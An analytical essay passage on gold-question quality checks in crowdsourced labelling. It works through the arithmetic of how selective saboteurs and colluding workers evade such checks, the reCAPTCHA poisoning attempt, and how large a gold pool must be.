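The objection is easier to see if a worker has a separate accuracy for each item instead of one overall. Let $a_i$ be the chance that a given worker answers item $i$ correctly, $G$ the gold pool and $T$ the worker's target items. A gold score estimates the first of these two averages, while the harm depends on the second:

$$A_G=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}a_i,\qquad A_T=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i\in T}a_i.$$

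The two averages will be close for a worker who is equally careful with everything. The rater who wants the phone to look good has an $A_T$ of 0, but an $A_G$ of 1 if the gold pool has no phone complaints in it.

Now compare that rater with an honest worker of the same skill. Write $x_i=1$ for a right answer to gold question $i$ and $x_i=0$ for a wrong one. If answers are independent, the probability of any particular record on the gold questions is

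$$\prod_{i}a_i^{x_i}(1-a_i)^{1-x_i},$$

where the product runs over the gold questions the worker answered. Only accuracies on gold appear in it. If none of those questions is a target, the two workers have the same $a_i$ throughout, so every possible record is exactly as likely from one as from the other. A requester who sees the record has learned nothing about which of the two produced it. This is as true of 19,000 gold questions as of 19, because a longer test only gives a more precise estimate of $A_G$, which the two workers share.

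Screening raises the proportion of saboteurs. Suppose 100 people turn up: 50 honest workers who are right 90% of the time, 49 coin-tossers, and one saboteur who does as well on gold as the honest workers. The running check at 70% leaves about 48 honest workers, one coin-tosser and, very probably, the saboteur, whose share has then risen from one in 100 to about one in 50. The labels as a whole are much better than before, but the requester has no grounds for extra confidence in the labels on the phone complaints.

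Kurve and colleagues do let accuracy vary by item, and they keep skill and intention apart. In their model, a worker with skill $d$ knows the answer to an item of difficulty $\tilde d$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(d-\tilde d)}},$$

where $a$ sets how sharply that chance rises with skill. Honest workers who know the answer give it, simple adversaries who know it choose one of the wrong answers, and anyone who doesn't know guesses. A more skilled adversary of this kind does more damage, because it takes skill to avoid the right answer reliably. Such people are also useful once the requester has identified them. On a two-way question, someone who is nearly always wrong is as informative as someone who is nearly always right, and the requester need only reverse the answers.

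Reversing the phone rater's answers would spoil 98% of them. The evasive adversary in the same model doesn't fit this rater either, because that adversary chooses items by difficulty, and complaints about one phone are no harder to read than complaints about another. A statistical method that looks for unusual errors on hard items would therefore not detect this rater.

### Gold drawn at random from the real work

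To include targets in the gold pool, the requester could draw items at random from the job, have an expert answer them, and mix them back in. If this works perfectly and no worker can tell which items are gold, the argument from identical records no longer applies, because gold has the same share of targets as the job, apart from chance variation.

How often will a worker meet a target among the gold questions? If the target share is $s$, each gold question misses the targets with probability $1-s$, so $k$ of them include at least one target with probability

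$$1-(1-s)^k.$$

At a 1% target share and 19 gold questions, this is $1-0.99^{19}$, or about 17%. To make the chance 95%, the requester needs $0.99^k$ to fall to 0.05:

$$k\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}=\frac{-2.9957}{-0.01005}\approx 298.1,$$

which means 299 gold questions.

| Target share | Chance that 19 gold questions include a target | Gold questions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (the phone complaints) | 32% | 149 |
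| 1% | 17% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 2,995 |

These numbers are per worker. On the Figure Eight settings, a worker would need another 289 pages after the first to reach 299 gold questions, with nine ordinary items on each page. That is 2,601 ordinary items, but the whole job has only 2,000. At a target share of 0.1%, the worker would have to complete nearly 27,000 ordinary items.

### Meeting a target is not detection

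Even when a saboteur falsifies a gold question, the requester sees only one wrong answer, and honest workers give wrong answers too. If a saboteur falsifies a targeted 1% of items and is right on 90% of the rest, their accuracy on random gold is $0.99\times0.90=0.891$. Their error rate is 10.9%, compared with 10% for an honest worker of the same skill.

This saboteur's chance of making the six or more mistakes that fail a test of 19 is

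$$1-(0.1116+0.2594+0.2856+0.1980+0.0969+0.0356)\approx1.3\%.$$

An honest worker fails the check 0.9% of the time. Of 1,000 saboteurs, the requester would remove about 13, and would have removed about nine of those anyway for honest mistakes. The stricter running check is not much better, removing 5.1% of the saboteurs and 3.8% of the honest workers.

A careful saboteur is less likely to be removed than most honest workers. The phone rater deliberately mislabels phone complaints and makes no other mistakes, so they score 98% on random gold if 2% of the items are phone complaints. The running check would remove about one such rater in 10,000, compared with about one in 26 honest workers who are right 90% of the time.

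This is partly because requesters set the 70% threshold to catch clickers. Suppose a requester instead designs a test to catch saboteurs by looking for workers whose error rate is above the honest 10%. The test must be long enough to catch 80% of saboteurs whose true error rate is 10.9%, while falsely flagging no more than 5% of honest workers.

With $k$ gold questions, a worker's observed error rate varies around the true rate $p$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/k}$. For the honest worker that is $0.3/\sqrt{k}$, and for the saboteur $0.3116/\sqrt{k}$. On the normal approximation, the cutoff has to be 1.645 standard deviations above the honest rate to keep false alarms to 5%, and 0.842 standard deviations below the saboteur's rate to catch 80%:

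$$0.100+\frac{1.645\times0.3}{\sqrt{k}}=0.109-\frac{0.842\times0.3116}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

Rearranging gives

$$\sqrt{k}=\frac{0.4935+0.2624}{0.009}\approx84.0,\qquad k\approx7{,}050.$$

The requester needs about 7,000 gold questions for each worker, with a cutoff at 10.6% errors. If one item in ten is a gold question, each worker would have to label about 70,000 items. Even then, the result would be hard to act on. With 74 honest workers and one saboteur, the requester should expect the test to flag nearly four honest workers, and it would flag the saboteur four times in five.

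Even this is generous, because it assumes the requester knows that the worker's honest error rate is exactly 10%. Error rates vary among honest workers, and if one has a rate of 10.9%, their number of mistakes will have the same average and spread as the saboteur's. Counting mistakes cannot distinguish the two, however many gold questions the requester uses.

A requester could tell the saboteur from the honest worker by where their mistakes fall. The saboteur misses every gold question about the phone, while the honest worker misses about one in ten and so would miss two out of two only 1% of the time. If the requester already suspects tampering with phone reviews, a handful of gold questions on that subject is more useful than thousands spread over the job. Without that suspicion, the requester has to check every subject. Checking 100 subjects with two gold questions each would, on average,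 make each honest worker look like a saboteur on one of them. The hard part is therefore choosing the subject in advance, and random gold questions don't help with that.

A one-strike rule would turn every meeting with a gold target into a removal, but it would remove most of the honest workforce too.

### Why disputed items tend to stay out of the gold pool

Random gold also assumes that an expert can settle any item drawn. Real gold pools leave some items out. Checco and colleagues require gold questions to have objective, unambiguous answers, and the requester has a practical reason to agree because workers who lose pay over a debatable question will complain.

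A false label is easiest to excuse on a debatable item. A saboteur who marks the review "Lovely screen, shame about the battery" as favourable can claim to have given more weight to the screen, and some honest workers will have done the same. Someone who marks "It broke after two days and they refused a refund" as favourable has no such excuse. A prudent saboteur would therefore falsify only debatable items.

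Suppose the requester puts the mixed review into the gold pool anyway. If the answer key says "unfavourable", honest workers will get it wrong and contest it, and the requester will probably withdraw it. If the requester instead accepts both answers, which Appen allows for its test questions, the saboteur's label counts as correct. Either way, the requester has no working gold question on that review.

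This is an inference from how requesters build and maintain gold. Nobody appears to have measured whether real saboteurs prefer disputed items. Gold also needn't exclude every doubtful case, because a requester can settle some of them with a rule, such as "mark the review by whether the customer would buy again".

The arithmetic of a majority vote suggests that a saboteur can do more harm on disputed items, where honest workers split and gold doesn't apply, than on clear ones. Suppose each honest worker has a 60% chance of marking the mixed review unfavourable. With three honest workers, the majority does so 65% of the time. If a saboteur who always says "favourable" replaces one of them, both of the others have to say "unfavourable", which happens 36% of the time. On a clear complaint that honest workers get right 95% of the time, the same replacement lowers the figure from 99% to 90%. One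 dishonest vote therefore moves the result by 29 percentage points on the disputed review and by 9 on the clear one.

### The reCAPTCHA control word

The reCAPTCHA system used people's answers to known items to judge their answers to unknown ones, on a very large scale. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a website sets to check that a visitor is a person and not a program, usually by showing distorted letters to type out. *reCAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, 2008) described a version that used what visitors typed to digitise old books and newspapers. It displayed two distorted words in random order. One was a *control word*, whose answer the system already had, and the other was a word that text-recognition software had probably misread.

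If a visitor typed the control word correctly, the system treated them as human and recorded their answer for the unknown word as a plausible guess. The control word was in effect a gold question and the unknown word an ordinary item, so there was one gold question for each ordinary item. The system also used redundancy, counting each human guess as one vote and each of two software guesses as half a vote, and it accepted a spelling once it had 2.5 votes.

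The method worked very well with ordinary visitors. von Ahn and colleagues compared its output with professional transcriptions of 50 *New York Times* articles and found that it got 99.1% of 24,080 words right, compared with 83.5% for standard software. The professional transcriptions had originally contained 189 errors, only slightly fewer than reCAPTCHA's 216. So among people with no reason to lie, a check on one word, together with the voting, was enough to get good answers to the other.

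von Ahn and colleagues also considered deliberate poisoning, which mattered because some of the control words came from users' earlier answers. An unknown word could become a control word only if its first three answers matched and all three came with correct control words. They put the chance of guessing three control words at one in $10^{15}$ and called the attack infeasible. This is a sound argument against a program that guesses at random. It doesn't apply to people who can read the control word and type it correctly, and visitors as a whole succeeded 96.1% of the time.

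Such people appeared in April 2009, when members of the web forum 4chan used automatic voting programs to stuff the ballot in *Time* magazine's online poll to choose the world's most influential person. Milian (2009), in *Time poll crowns 4chan founder moot ‘most influential person’*, reported the outcome in the *Los Angeles Times* and pointed readers to a blog with a detailed account of the manipulation. According to that account, Music Machinery's *moot wins, Time Inc. loses* (2009), *Time* stopped the programs by adding reCAPTCHA. The group's next idea was to answer as a selectively reliable worker might, typing the control word correctly and entering the same obscene word for every unknown one. Once enough unknown words carried that false label, their programs would be able to get through by typing it.

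The attempt failed, and Hackaday's *Time's Poll Hacked* (2009) also reported it as clever but unsuccessful. The group went back to voting by hand, and the strongest evidence of people answering only the control word comes from this stage. Their written guidelines told volunteers how to spot the word that counted and said that typing it alone should be accepted. Music Machinery reports that this roughly doubled their speed. Maurer, reCAPTCHA's chief engineer, replied under the post that typing one word was only "marginally effective", because people weren't very good at telling which word was which.

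The reported figure of 200,000 is safer to read as a ceiling on the false words the group entered than as a count of them. Von Ahn told Music Machinery that 200,000 CAPTCHAs with the false word wouldn't come close to poisoning the database, but he gave the same figure for all the votes the group submitted after *Time* added reCAPTCHA. In reply to a forum post by Scott C (2009), in *Time.com Hack of reCAPTCHA*, the support staff likewise said that the group had typed about 200,000 CAPTCHAs by hand, over hundreds of hours. Von Ahn added that the service handled over 400 million CAPTCHAs a week, that it sent each word to several random users, and that the group would have needed at least 100 times as many to make any progress. He and Maurer were defending their own product, but the arithmetic supports them. Even if all 200,000 had contained the false word and arrived in one week, they would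 have been 0.05% of the answers. A false word that matched neither software guess needed three human votes, and the chance that the first three people shown a given word were all taking part in the plan would have been about one in eight billion. With 100 times as many false answers, it would have been about one in 8,000.

These people could easily answer the control word, so it didn't protect the unknown word from them. The unknown word was protected because there were many honest users and nobody could choose which unknown words to receive. The phone job has much less of that protection, because it has only 75 workers. If ten of them colluded, and the platform assigned reviews at random, they would fill at least two of the three places on about 4.5% of the items. That would include about two of the forty complaints, which they would recognise on sight.

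Google has since withdrawn support for this first version of reCAPTCHA. Its help page for developers later described a system that judged visitors on their whole engagement with the test "rather than on the solution alone". That may be a better way to tell people from programs, but it is no better than the control word at showing whether a person is labelling honestly.

### Whether a small target share matters

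A requester may accept all of this and still not be very worried. If a saboteur has to keep false labels to 1% or 2% of the total to avoid detection, ordinary mistakes do more damage to the dataset as a whole.

For some uses, a few false answers do little harm. Suppose the requester bought one answer per review and wants to know what proportion of all 2,000 reviews are favourable. Falsifying all forty phone complaints changes the result by two percentage points. In a digitised newspaper archive, a few false words are a nuisance, but most readers could spot them from the context.

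The same forty labels move the phone's own result from 0% favourable to 100%. If the false labels are a share $s$ of the job and all fall within a group that makes up a share $g$, they can shift that group's average by up to $s/g$. Here both shares are 2%, so the ratio is 1. Honest mistakes don't concentrate in this way. Workers who are right 90% of the time would mislabel about four of the forty complaints if each complaint got one answer, and about one if the requester took the majority of three answers.

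Some requesters act on single labels, and for them the share of items a saboteur targets hardly matters. If five of the 2,000 reviews report that a battery caught fire, a saboteur can hide all five by mislabeling 0.25% of the reviews. Nineteen random gold questions would include at least one of the five less than 5% of the time.

Harm can also spread when workers build on one another's answers. In 2011, a team from the University of California, San Diego, invited the public to help it solve a puzzle set by DARPA, the American military's research agency. *High-tech analysis of a 2011 DARPA Challenge shows why we can't have nice things* describes how saboteurs undid the work faster than many genuine users could repair it, and twice forced the team to restore a saved copy. Unlike the phone rater's selective dishonesty, this was open vandalism, which the team could find by searching its database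 for patterns of destruction. But it shows that the damage depends on how the requester uses the answers as well as on how many are false, so labels that train a model need to be considered separately.

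## Whether workers can tell gold from ordinary items

The arguments for gold as a measurement and as an incentive both depend on workers not knowing which items are gold. With the Figure Eight settings, anyone who has used the platform before can recognize ten of the nineteen gold questions, because those ten fill a worker's first page. The assumption therefore concerns the other nine, which appear on later pages. Appen tells requesters to make test questions indistinguishable from the rest of the data, so that workers will behave the same way on both.

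### How workers come to recognise gold

Repetition is the hardest clue to avoid. A gold pool is much smaller than the job, so each gold question has to go to many more workers than each ordinary item does. An item's *exposure* is the number of workers who have seen it. On the Figure Eight settings, 75 workers each answer 19 gold questions from a pool of 100. That makes 1,425 answers, or an average exposure of about 14 per gold question, compared with three for every ordinary item. A larger pool would narrow the gap but cost more. The platform never shows a worker the same gold question twice in a job, so workers can notice the repetition only if they compare questions with each other or if the requester reuses the gold in a later job.

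A requester can also cause repetition by accident. In Appen's current product, requesters make test questions from items already in their dataset, and Appen warns them not to add the same items to the job again as ordinary work.

Feedback is a more direct clue, because a worker who misses a gold question and then sees the right answer, with an explanation, knows that the item was gold. Appen's *Test Question Creation Interface* says that requesters should ideally not reuse test questions across jobs, because long-term workers may learn the answers to the ones they get wrong. For requesters who have to reuse them, it suggests keeping some "secret" test questions, on which the worker gets no feedback. However, these secret questions don't count towards a worker's accuracy and can't lead to removal, and the requester has to mark them by hand from a downloaded report.

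If the platform explains gold questions only when workers miss them, the workers who most need checking learn the most about which items are gold. A careful worker who answers every gold question correctly is never told which items they were.

Companies that check labels in other ways also have to decide whether to explain their checks to workers. Reviewers who audit contractors on OpenAI projects are instructed not to tell a contractor why they suspect AI use, since people who know the signs can hide them more easily, according to *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, a September 2026 news report in International Business Times.

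Gold questions are often older than the items around them, which can make them recognisable. Suppose the requester changes "favourable" to "positive" halfway through the reviews project and forgets to update the gold. Workers could then identify the gold questions in later batches by their old wording. An outdated file name or a missing date could have the same effect.

Some workers look for clues of this kind. Naderi and Cutler caught fifteen who had found one in the video files, though it revealed the right answers, not which items were gold. All fifteen were already under suspicion, so the result doesn't show how common such workers are.

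Gold can also stand out because its answers are too clear. A requester who uses only highly certain questions, as *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* recommends, leaves a trace if many of the ordinary items are doubtful. Say a page of ten reviews has four mixed ones, and the requester never uses mixed reviews as gold. A worker who has noticed this knows that the gold question is one of the other six. That isn't much help in finding it, because the chance for each clear review has only gone from one in ten to one in six. But the worker also knows that none of the four mixed reviews is a test. The phone rater doesn't need to find the gold. They only need to be confident that a particular complaint isn't gold, which is a much easier problem. (An attention check that tells the reader which button to press is the extreme case of clear gold, since anyone who reads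 it will recognise it.)

Finally, workers talk to one another, mostly for innocent reasons. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), a study of people who label data and the organisations they work for, reproduces part of a guide that one platform worker wrote for others about a task called "No Hatred", with tips on avoiding a ban and what newcomers need to know to understand the task. The study also describes outsourcing firms where workers share an office and constantly advise one another on how to finish projects faster and more easily. Such advice may well improve the labels, but workers could use the same channels to share test questions.

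### Four jobs with the same gold

In *Programmatic Gold*, Oleson and colleagues reported on four successive CrowdFlower jobs that used the same set of gold questions. Workers who had failed the gold questions at first later learned them, and overall accuracy fell from 97% to 85%. On the 2,000 reviews, that would mean 300 wrong labels instead of 60.

The pass threshold probably kept careless workers out only until they had memorised the gold questions. Gold scores would not have warned the requester, because these workers were getting better at the gold questions while the real labels got worse. A worker who wanted the money and had a good memory could have done this alone, without colluding or wishing the requester harm.

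This observation comes from a company's ordinary business, not a controlled experiment, so changes in the workforce or the data between jobs may explain some of the fall. Oleson and colleagues were also proposing generated gold as the remedy, which may have given them a reason to emphasize the problem. But errors increased fivefold, which is a large change in the expected direction.

### Workers who pool what they have seen

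Checco and colleagues showed that workers who pool what they have seen can identify gold questions while a job is still running, because those questions recur more often than ordinary items.

Checco and colleagues tested this on the logs of a finished job in which 336 workers had made 29,594 judgements about sentences from political texts. They chose this job as a hard case for the workers. The gold questions had the same design and structure as the others, so repetition was the only clue. About one question in eight was gold. Ten people had answered each ordinary item, and the totals imply an average of about 18 for each gold question, which is a much smaller gap than between 14 and three.

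Checco and colleagues then simulated what would have happened if every worker had joined in. The simulated workers answered only the items they took for gold. They did as well as the real workers on gold they recognised and answered at random on gold they missed. Early in the job, the group had seen too little to recognise gold well, but average accuracy on gold stayed above the 70% threshold in every version of the simulation. Time per page fell to as little as a fifth of the original, which corresponds to answering two questions out of ten. Workers saved the most time when gold was scarcer or the requester had bought fewer answers per ordinary item, conditions that the researchers think are closer to normal practice.

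A second set of logs held 76,183 judgements from 230 workers. In the simulation with these logs, the time fell by about half, and accuracy on gold dropped by 4% but again stayed above the threshold.

The time savings depend on the assumption that workers spend no time on the items they ignore. They measure how much of a page a worker could skip, and nobody actually worked at that speed. The accuracy result is an average over workers, so some workers could still fail even though the average is above 70%.

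A bigger limitation is that all the workers in the simulations collude. Checco and colleagues estimated the results for a smaller group from their existing curves, without simulating one. If only 10% of the workers take part, the group can at best learn by the end of the job what the full workforce would have learned after a tenth of it. At that point the time saved is negligible. With the Figure Eight settings, a tenth of the workforce is seven or eight people, who together would see each gold question only about 1.4 times on average.

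The estimate for small groups is reassuring about lazy workers, who want to save time, but it doesn't show that a small group of saboteurs would gain nothing. The phone rater reads every review anyway, so recognising gold saves them no time. They want to know whether a few complaints are safe to falsify. They can also be overcautious with little loss, because if they mistake an ordinary complaint for gold, they label it honestly and give up only one false label. A lazy worker who makes the same mistake has to do work they had hoped to skip.

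### What workers did when they knew

The simulated workers ignored everything that didn't look like gold because the researchers had programmed them to. Checco and colleagues also tested real people. They asked 244 workers from 46 countries to read customer reviews of shoes and clothes and decide whether each one mentioned a problem with size, a problem with fit, or neither. Each page had four ordinary items and one gold question. Some workers saw no marks, some saw a mark on every gold question, and some saw unreliable marks, which missed a third of the gold questions and flagged another third with low confidence.

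| Accuracy | No marks | Every gold question marked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary items, all pages | 65.9% | 89.0% |
| Ordinary items, after the first three pages | 63.6% | 92.3% |
| Gold questions, all pages | 81.9% | 86.9% |
| Gold questions, after the first three pages | 76.1% | 85.6% |

Workers spent more time on the marked questions, but they were still more accurate on ordinary items than workers who saw no marks. This difference was statistically significant only when the researchers excluded the first three pages, during which workers were still finding out whether to trust the marks. Checco and colleagues suggest that workers may do better when they don't have to worry about hidden monitoring.

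We can be fairly confident that accuracy on ordinary items didn't fall. It is much less clear that the marks raised it, because most of the difference may come from the other group's poor accuracy. In a pilot run, average accuracy on ordinary items was 89.7%, almost exactly what workers with marks scored in the experiment. The result for later pages also seems to depend on rather few people. The experiment collected 1,500 answers, about six per worker, so probably only a minority got past the third page.

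Workers who saw unreliable marks performed about the same as workers who saw none. Checco and colleagues attribute this to lack of trust, which suggests that workers have to be fairly sure which items are gold before that knowledge changes how they work.

It may also matter that the marks came from the requester and that the workers knew they were in an experiment. Workers whose employer points out the tests may well suspect that the employer is watching the other items too. They would have less reason to suspect this if a friend had told them which items were tests.

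*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* also had an encouraging result with visible gold. A worker finds out that an item was gold only after submitting an answer, and then gets detailed feedback on it. Workers drew a box around every face in a photograph, which had between one and 14 faces. The researchers scored each box by how closely it overlapped the correct one, and gave zero for a missed face.

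Workers averaged 73.7 out of 100 without visible gold and 75.5 with one visible gold question for every four ordinary items. The average reached 79.3 in a version that also showed workers a running score, paid bonuses for good work, and blocked people who repeatedly failed the gold. The 7% improvement that the paper reports is the relative increase from 73.7 to 79.3, a rise of 5.6 points. Regular gold also seems to have kept people careful. Accuracy declined over time when there was no visible gold, or when it all came at the start, but held steady when gold questions kept appearing.

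The study compared visible gold with work that had no visible gold, so it can't show whether visible gold is better than hidden gold. It shows that feedback helps a little and that feedback with bonuses and blocking helps more. By the time workers learned that an item was gold, it was too late to treat it differently, but they could still have told other people about it, as the researchers warn.

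### Why recognition matters more with some workers

CrowdFlower's accuracy fell by 12 points after workers learned to recognize the gold, while in both experiments workers who knew about the gold did as well as others or better. These results are compatible because the workers probably wanted different things. Recognizing gold does little harm among workers who are trying to do the job properly, since they can use it to learn the rules and have no reason to get ordinary items wrong. Workers who only want to pass the test can concentrate on the gold and neglect everything else, so the gold no longer tests them, even though their scores look as good as anyone's.

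Neither experiment included saboteurs. The workers who read shoe reviews had, as far as anyone knows, no stake in whether a customer complained about the fit. The researchers who studied visible gold recruited from a pool of more than 8,000 people already qualified for that kind of work, and they describe the pool as excluding workers who would spam the task on purpose. Yet some paid workers deliberately give bad answers. One contractor who had trained models for several firms told 404 Media, a technology news site, that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output, as International Business Times reported. This is a single anonymous account, and it describes someone who was careless or contrary in general rather than only on selected items. Still, results from cooperative workers don't carry over to everybody.

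For a worker who is weighing a bribe, even imperfect recognition removes most of the deterrent. Under a one-strike rule, the threat of removal deters any bribe smaller than the loss $L$ multiplied by the odds that the item is gold, $p/(1-p)$. Suppose the worker fails to recognise a share $m$ of the gold questions and wrongly takes a share $f$ of the ordinary items for gold. Among the items that look ordinary to this worker, the odds of gold are lower, and the threat deters only bribes below

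$$L\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m}{1-f}.$$

With $L=\$50$ and $p=5\%$, the limit was \$2.63 for a worker who couldn't recognise gold at all. A worker who recognises 80% of it, and mistakes 10% of ordinary items for gold, has $m=0.2$ and $f=0.1$. The last fraction is then about 0.22, so the limit falls to 58 cents. If a worker recognises all the gold, $m$ and the limit are both zero, however large the penalty.

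Gold that the requester draws at random from the real work also fails if workers can recognise it. If the phone rater recognised a phone complaint as gold, they would mark it unfavourable, keep a perfect score, and go on marking the other phone complaints favourable.

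## How large the gold pool must be and how often to replace it

Gold questions repeat more often than ordinary items because the requester has few of them. The requester can write more, or can *refresh* the pool by replacing questions that too many workers have seen. A short calculation shows how many gold questions each remedy requires.

### Matching the exposure of ordinary items

Suppose a job has $N$ ordinary items and $r$ workers answer each one. Each worker answers $k$ gold questions and $m$ ordinary items. The job then needs $Nr/m$ workers, who between them give $Nrk/m$ answers to gold. With a pool of $G$ questions, the average exposure of a gold question is $Nrk/(mG)$. This is no higher than $r$, the exposure of an ordinary item, when

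$$G\ge\frac{Nk}{m}.$$

The number of answers per item, $r$, cancels out. Collecting six answers per item instead of three doubles the exposure of ordinary items, but it also takes twice as many workers, which doubles the exposure of gold items.

If the pool is smaller than this, its average exposure reaches $r$ after $w$ workers, where $wk/G=r$, so the refresh is due after

$$w=\frac{rG}{k}$$

workers.

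In the example with 2,000 reviews, 100 gold questions and three answers per review, if workers stay for nine pages, $k=19$ and $m=81$. The requester then needs either a pool of about 469 gold questions or a refresh after about 16 workers. If workers leave after one page, $k=11$ and $m=9$, so the requester needs either about 2,444 gold questions or a refresh after about 27 workers.

Refreshing the pool doesn't reduce the number of gold questions needed. The job needs about 75 workers who each complete nine pages, and they would use up nearly five pools of 100, which is again 469 questions. The advantage is that an expert can write the questions while the job runs.

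Refreshing the gold also hides it less well than using a large pool from the start. After 16 workers, each of the first 100 gold questions has been shown three times on average, while each review has been shown 0.65 times. If the platform collects all three answers to some reviews before it starts on others, the gold will look much like the finished reviews. If it spreads the work over all 2,000 reviews from the beginning, almost every item that three workers have seen will be gold. Starting with a pool of 469 gold questions keeps the two averages equal throughout the job.

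### Why short stays are costly

The difference comes from the ten gold questions on the entry page. An annotator who completes nine more pages labels 81 reviews after answering those ten, while one who completes only one more page answers 11 gold questions in total to label nine reviews.

| Pages each worker does after the entry page | Workers needed | Gold pool for equal exposure | Refresh due with a pool of 100 |
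|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 667 | 2,444 | after 27 workers, 4% of the job |
| 3 | 223 | 963 | after 23 workers, 10% of the job |
| 9 | 75 | 469 | after 16 workers, 21% of the job |
| 30 | 23 | 296 | after 7 or 8 workers, 34% of the job |

Real workers don't all stay for the same time, but only the number of workers matters. The job always takes about 667 pages of work with one gold question on each, and every worker adds ten more showings on the entry page. With $W$ workers, the pool needed for equal exposure is

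$$\frac{N}{9}+\frac{10W}{r}\approx222+3.3\,W.$$

The pool therefore needs 3.3 more questions for each extra person who opens the entry page, whether or not they pass. If 75 applicants fail while 75 get in, the required pool grows from 469 questions to about 720.

The entry page is a worse problem than repetition because workers know it is all gold without counting anything. Checco and colleagues based their reassuring estimate for small groups on repeats alone. Suppose eight of the 75 workers show one another their entry pages. If the platform draws both entry and hidden gold at random from one pool of 100 questions, each of the eight will recognise about 52% of their hidden gold with certainty. With a pool of 469, they will each recognise 14%.

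The requester can avoid this by keeping separate gold for the entry page. Appen lets requesters mark each test question for the quiz, for the later work, or for both. Hidden gold then appears once for every nine reviews however long workers stay, so a pool of 222 is enough to match exposure. The entry questions will leak, and some people will get in by memorising the answers, but the hidden gold will still test them afterwards.

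### What equal averages leave visible

Gold questions can still stand out when they are shown as often on average as ordinary reviews, because individual questions vary around the average. If the platform draws from the 469 at random, about 35% of the gold questions will be shown four or more times. An ordinary review normally gets exactly three showings, though a few get a fourth when the platform replaces a removed worker's answer. A group with full records could therefore be nearly certain that anything seen four times was gold. The requester would need a pool of about 1,700 to bring that 35% down to 1%.

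Counting how often each gold question is shown and retiring it after its third showing takes fewer questions, at most 469 in all. Some platforms already keep this count. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, shows requesters how many times workers have completed each test item and how accurate they were, according to its *Rapid Quality*. CVAT, a tool for labelling images and video, lists how often each gold image appears in a job, according to its *Automated QA, Review & Honeypots*.

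When a requester disables a test question on Appen, some of the workers removed for missing it can come back, so disabling leaked gold also discards some of the evidence it produced. In CVAT's hidden-gold mode, the requester can exclude images from the pool but can't add new ones once the task exists, so adding new gold requires starting another task.

### How fast a group could recognise gold

Checco and colleagues modelled how workers recognise gold questions, using the same job of 2,000 items and 100 gold questions. In their model, all workers pool what they have seen and recognise a gold question once it has appeared more often than ordinary items. The chance of recognising one is above 99.9% once 50 workers have entered the job, even if each completes only ten questions. Adding more gold makes recognition much slower. If gold is more than 16% of the job and the average worker answers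 30 questions, the chance is still below 20% when a quarter of the work is finished.

These figures come from the paper, and the exposure rule doesn't reproduce them. Counting showings gives a lower number for the small pool. If each of 50 workers sees 11 of the 100 gold questions, about 81% of the questions will have been shown more than three times. Either number is bad for a requester who expects 667 such workers. The favourable result calls for more caution, because it stops a quarter of the way through and the group keeps learning after that.

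The model's simplifications cause errors in both directions. It omits ordinary items that the group would mistake for gold, which makes the group look better at recognizing gold than it is. But a group can often pick out gold from smaller differences in frequency than the model assumes, so the model also makes recognition look harder than it is. It also assumes that every worker does the same number of pages, while in real jobs a few people do much of the work.

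### What the platforms advise

*Programmatic Gold*, by Oleson and colleagues, describes CrowdFlower's practice of having at least 200 gold questions for every 20,000 ordinary items. A job that got through 20,000 items a day needed a new set every day. The paper considers gold-to-work ratios from 1:7 to 1:17. At those ratios, showing each gold question only as often as each ordinary item would take a pool of about 1,180 to 2,860 questions for 20,000 items, six to 14 times CrowdFlower's minimum. With three answers per item, each question in a pool of 200 would be shown 18 to 43 times over the day's 20,000 items.

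Daily replacement at that scale stops workers from reusing what they memorised the day before, which was the problem in CrowdFlower's four successive jobs. It would do much less against a group that shares questions as they come up.

Current recommendations for pool size are mostly based on concerns other than gold exposure. Appen recommends 50 to 100 test questions per job and gives speed as the reason for having more, because a larger pool lets each person do more pages. In an example from Appen's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a job has 15 test questions and ten rows per page. The entry page uses ten of the questions, leaving one for each of five work pages, which hold 45 ordinary items in total. Every worker who reaches that limit has seen the entire gold pool, so the gold is more exposed than the ordinary items unless the job has only 45 of them. If gold must be no more exposed than ordinary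 items, 100 test questions are enough for a job of about 426 reviews when each worker does nine pages, or about 82 when each does one.

CVAT recommends that gold make up 5% to 15% of a dataset, and uses the same example of 100 in 2,000. The aim is to estimate quality reliably at a bearable cost. CVAT also lists as an advantage of hidden gold that the number of gold images doesn't have to grow with the number of jobs. This is true for measuring quality, because the precision of a score depends on how many gold answers the requester collects, not on how many different questions they come from. But the pool does have to grow in proportion to $N$ if the gold is to stay secret.

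CVAT's *Quality Control for Annotation* warns that people may start to recognise the gold images if there are too few of them, especially if they get immediate feedback, and recommends a larger pool so that each job can have its own. Its worked example splits 100 images into five jobs of 20 and adds two gold images to each job from a pool of three. The three images are therefore shown ten times in total, and anyone who takes two jobs will see at least one of them again. The example has no entry page, so the exposure rule only requires the pool, as a percentage of the dataset, to be at least as large as the percentage of gold added to each job. Here that means ten images instead of three.

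The crowdsourcing platform Toloka sets a lower minimum of 1% gold in *How to check Tolokers*, and recognises that some requesters can't regularly add new control questions and keep them up to date. Age alone is a reason to replace gold. Scale AI's *Quality Debugging in Rapid* warns that test items built on an outdated set of categories may no longer look identical to the live work. A requester who changes the categories should remove the old gold that day, even if only one worker has seen it.

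None of this guidance specifies how many times a requester should show a question before replacing it. That may be sensible, because the right number depends on how many workers label each item and whether they talk to one another. A worker who acts alone and never sees the same gold question twice can't learn to recognize it, so replacing gold to stop that person would waste money.

A requester can find out whether gold has leaked by holding some of it back. The expert writes 200 questions, and the requester uses a random 100 first and adds the rest later. The two sets should be equally hard, so if workers do much better on the old set, they have probably learned it. If they score 95% on old gold and 85% on new, about 300 answers to each set would make chance an unlikely explanation. The reviews job collects 1,425 gold answers, which is enough for this test. The test wouldn't reveal the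 rater who wants the phone to look good, because that rater can answer old and new gold equally well.

### What slows recognition, and what it costs

A bigger pool works, but an expert has to answer every question in it. Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the share of gold from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of the crowd's work. They assume workers earn the minimum wage, and they take the cost of writing gold, more than four times that wage, from an earlier study.

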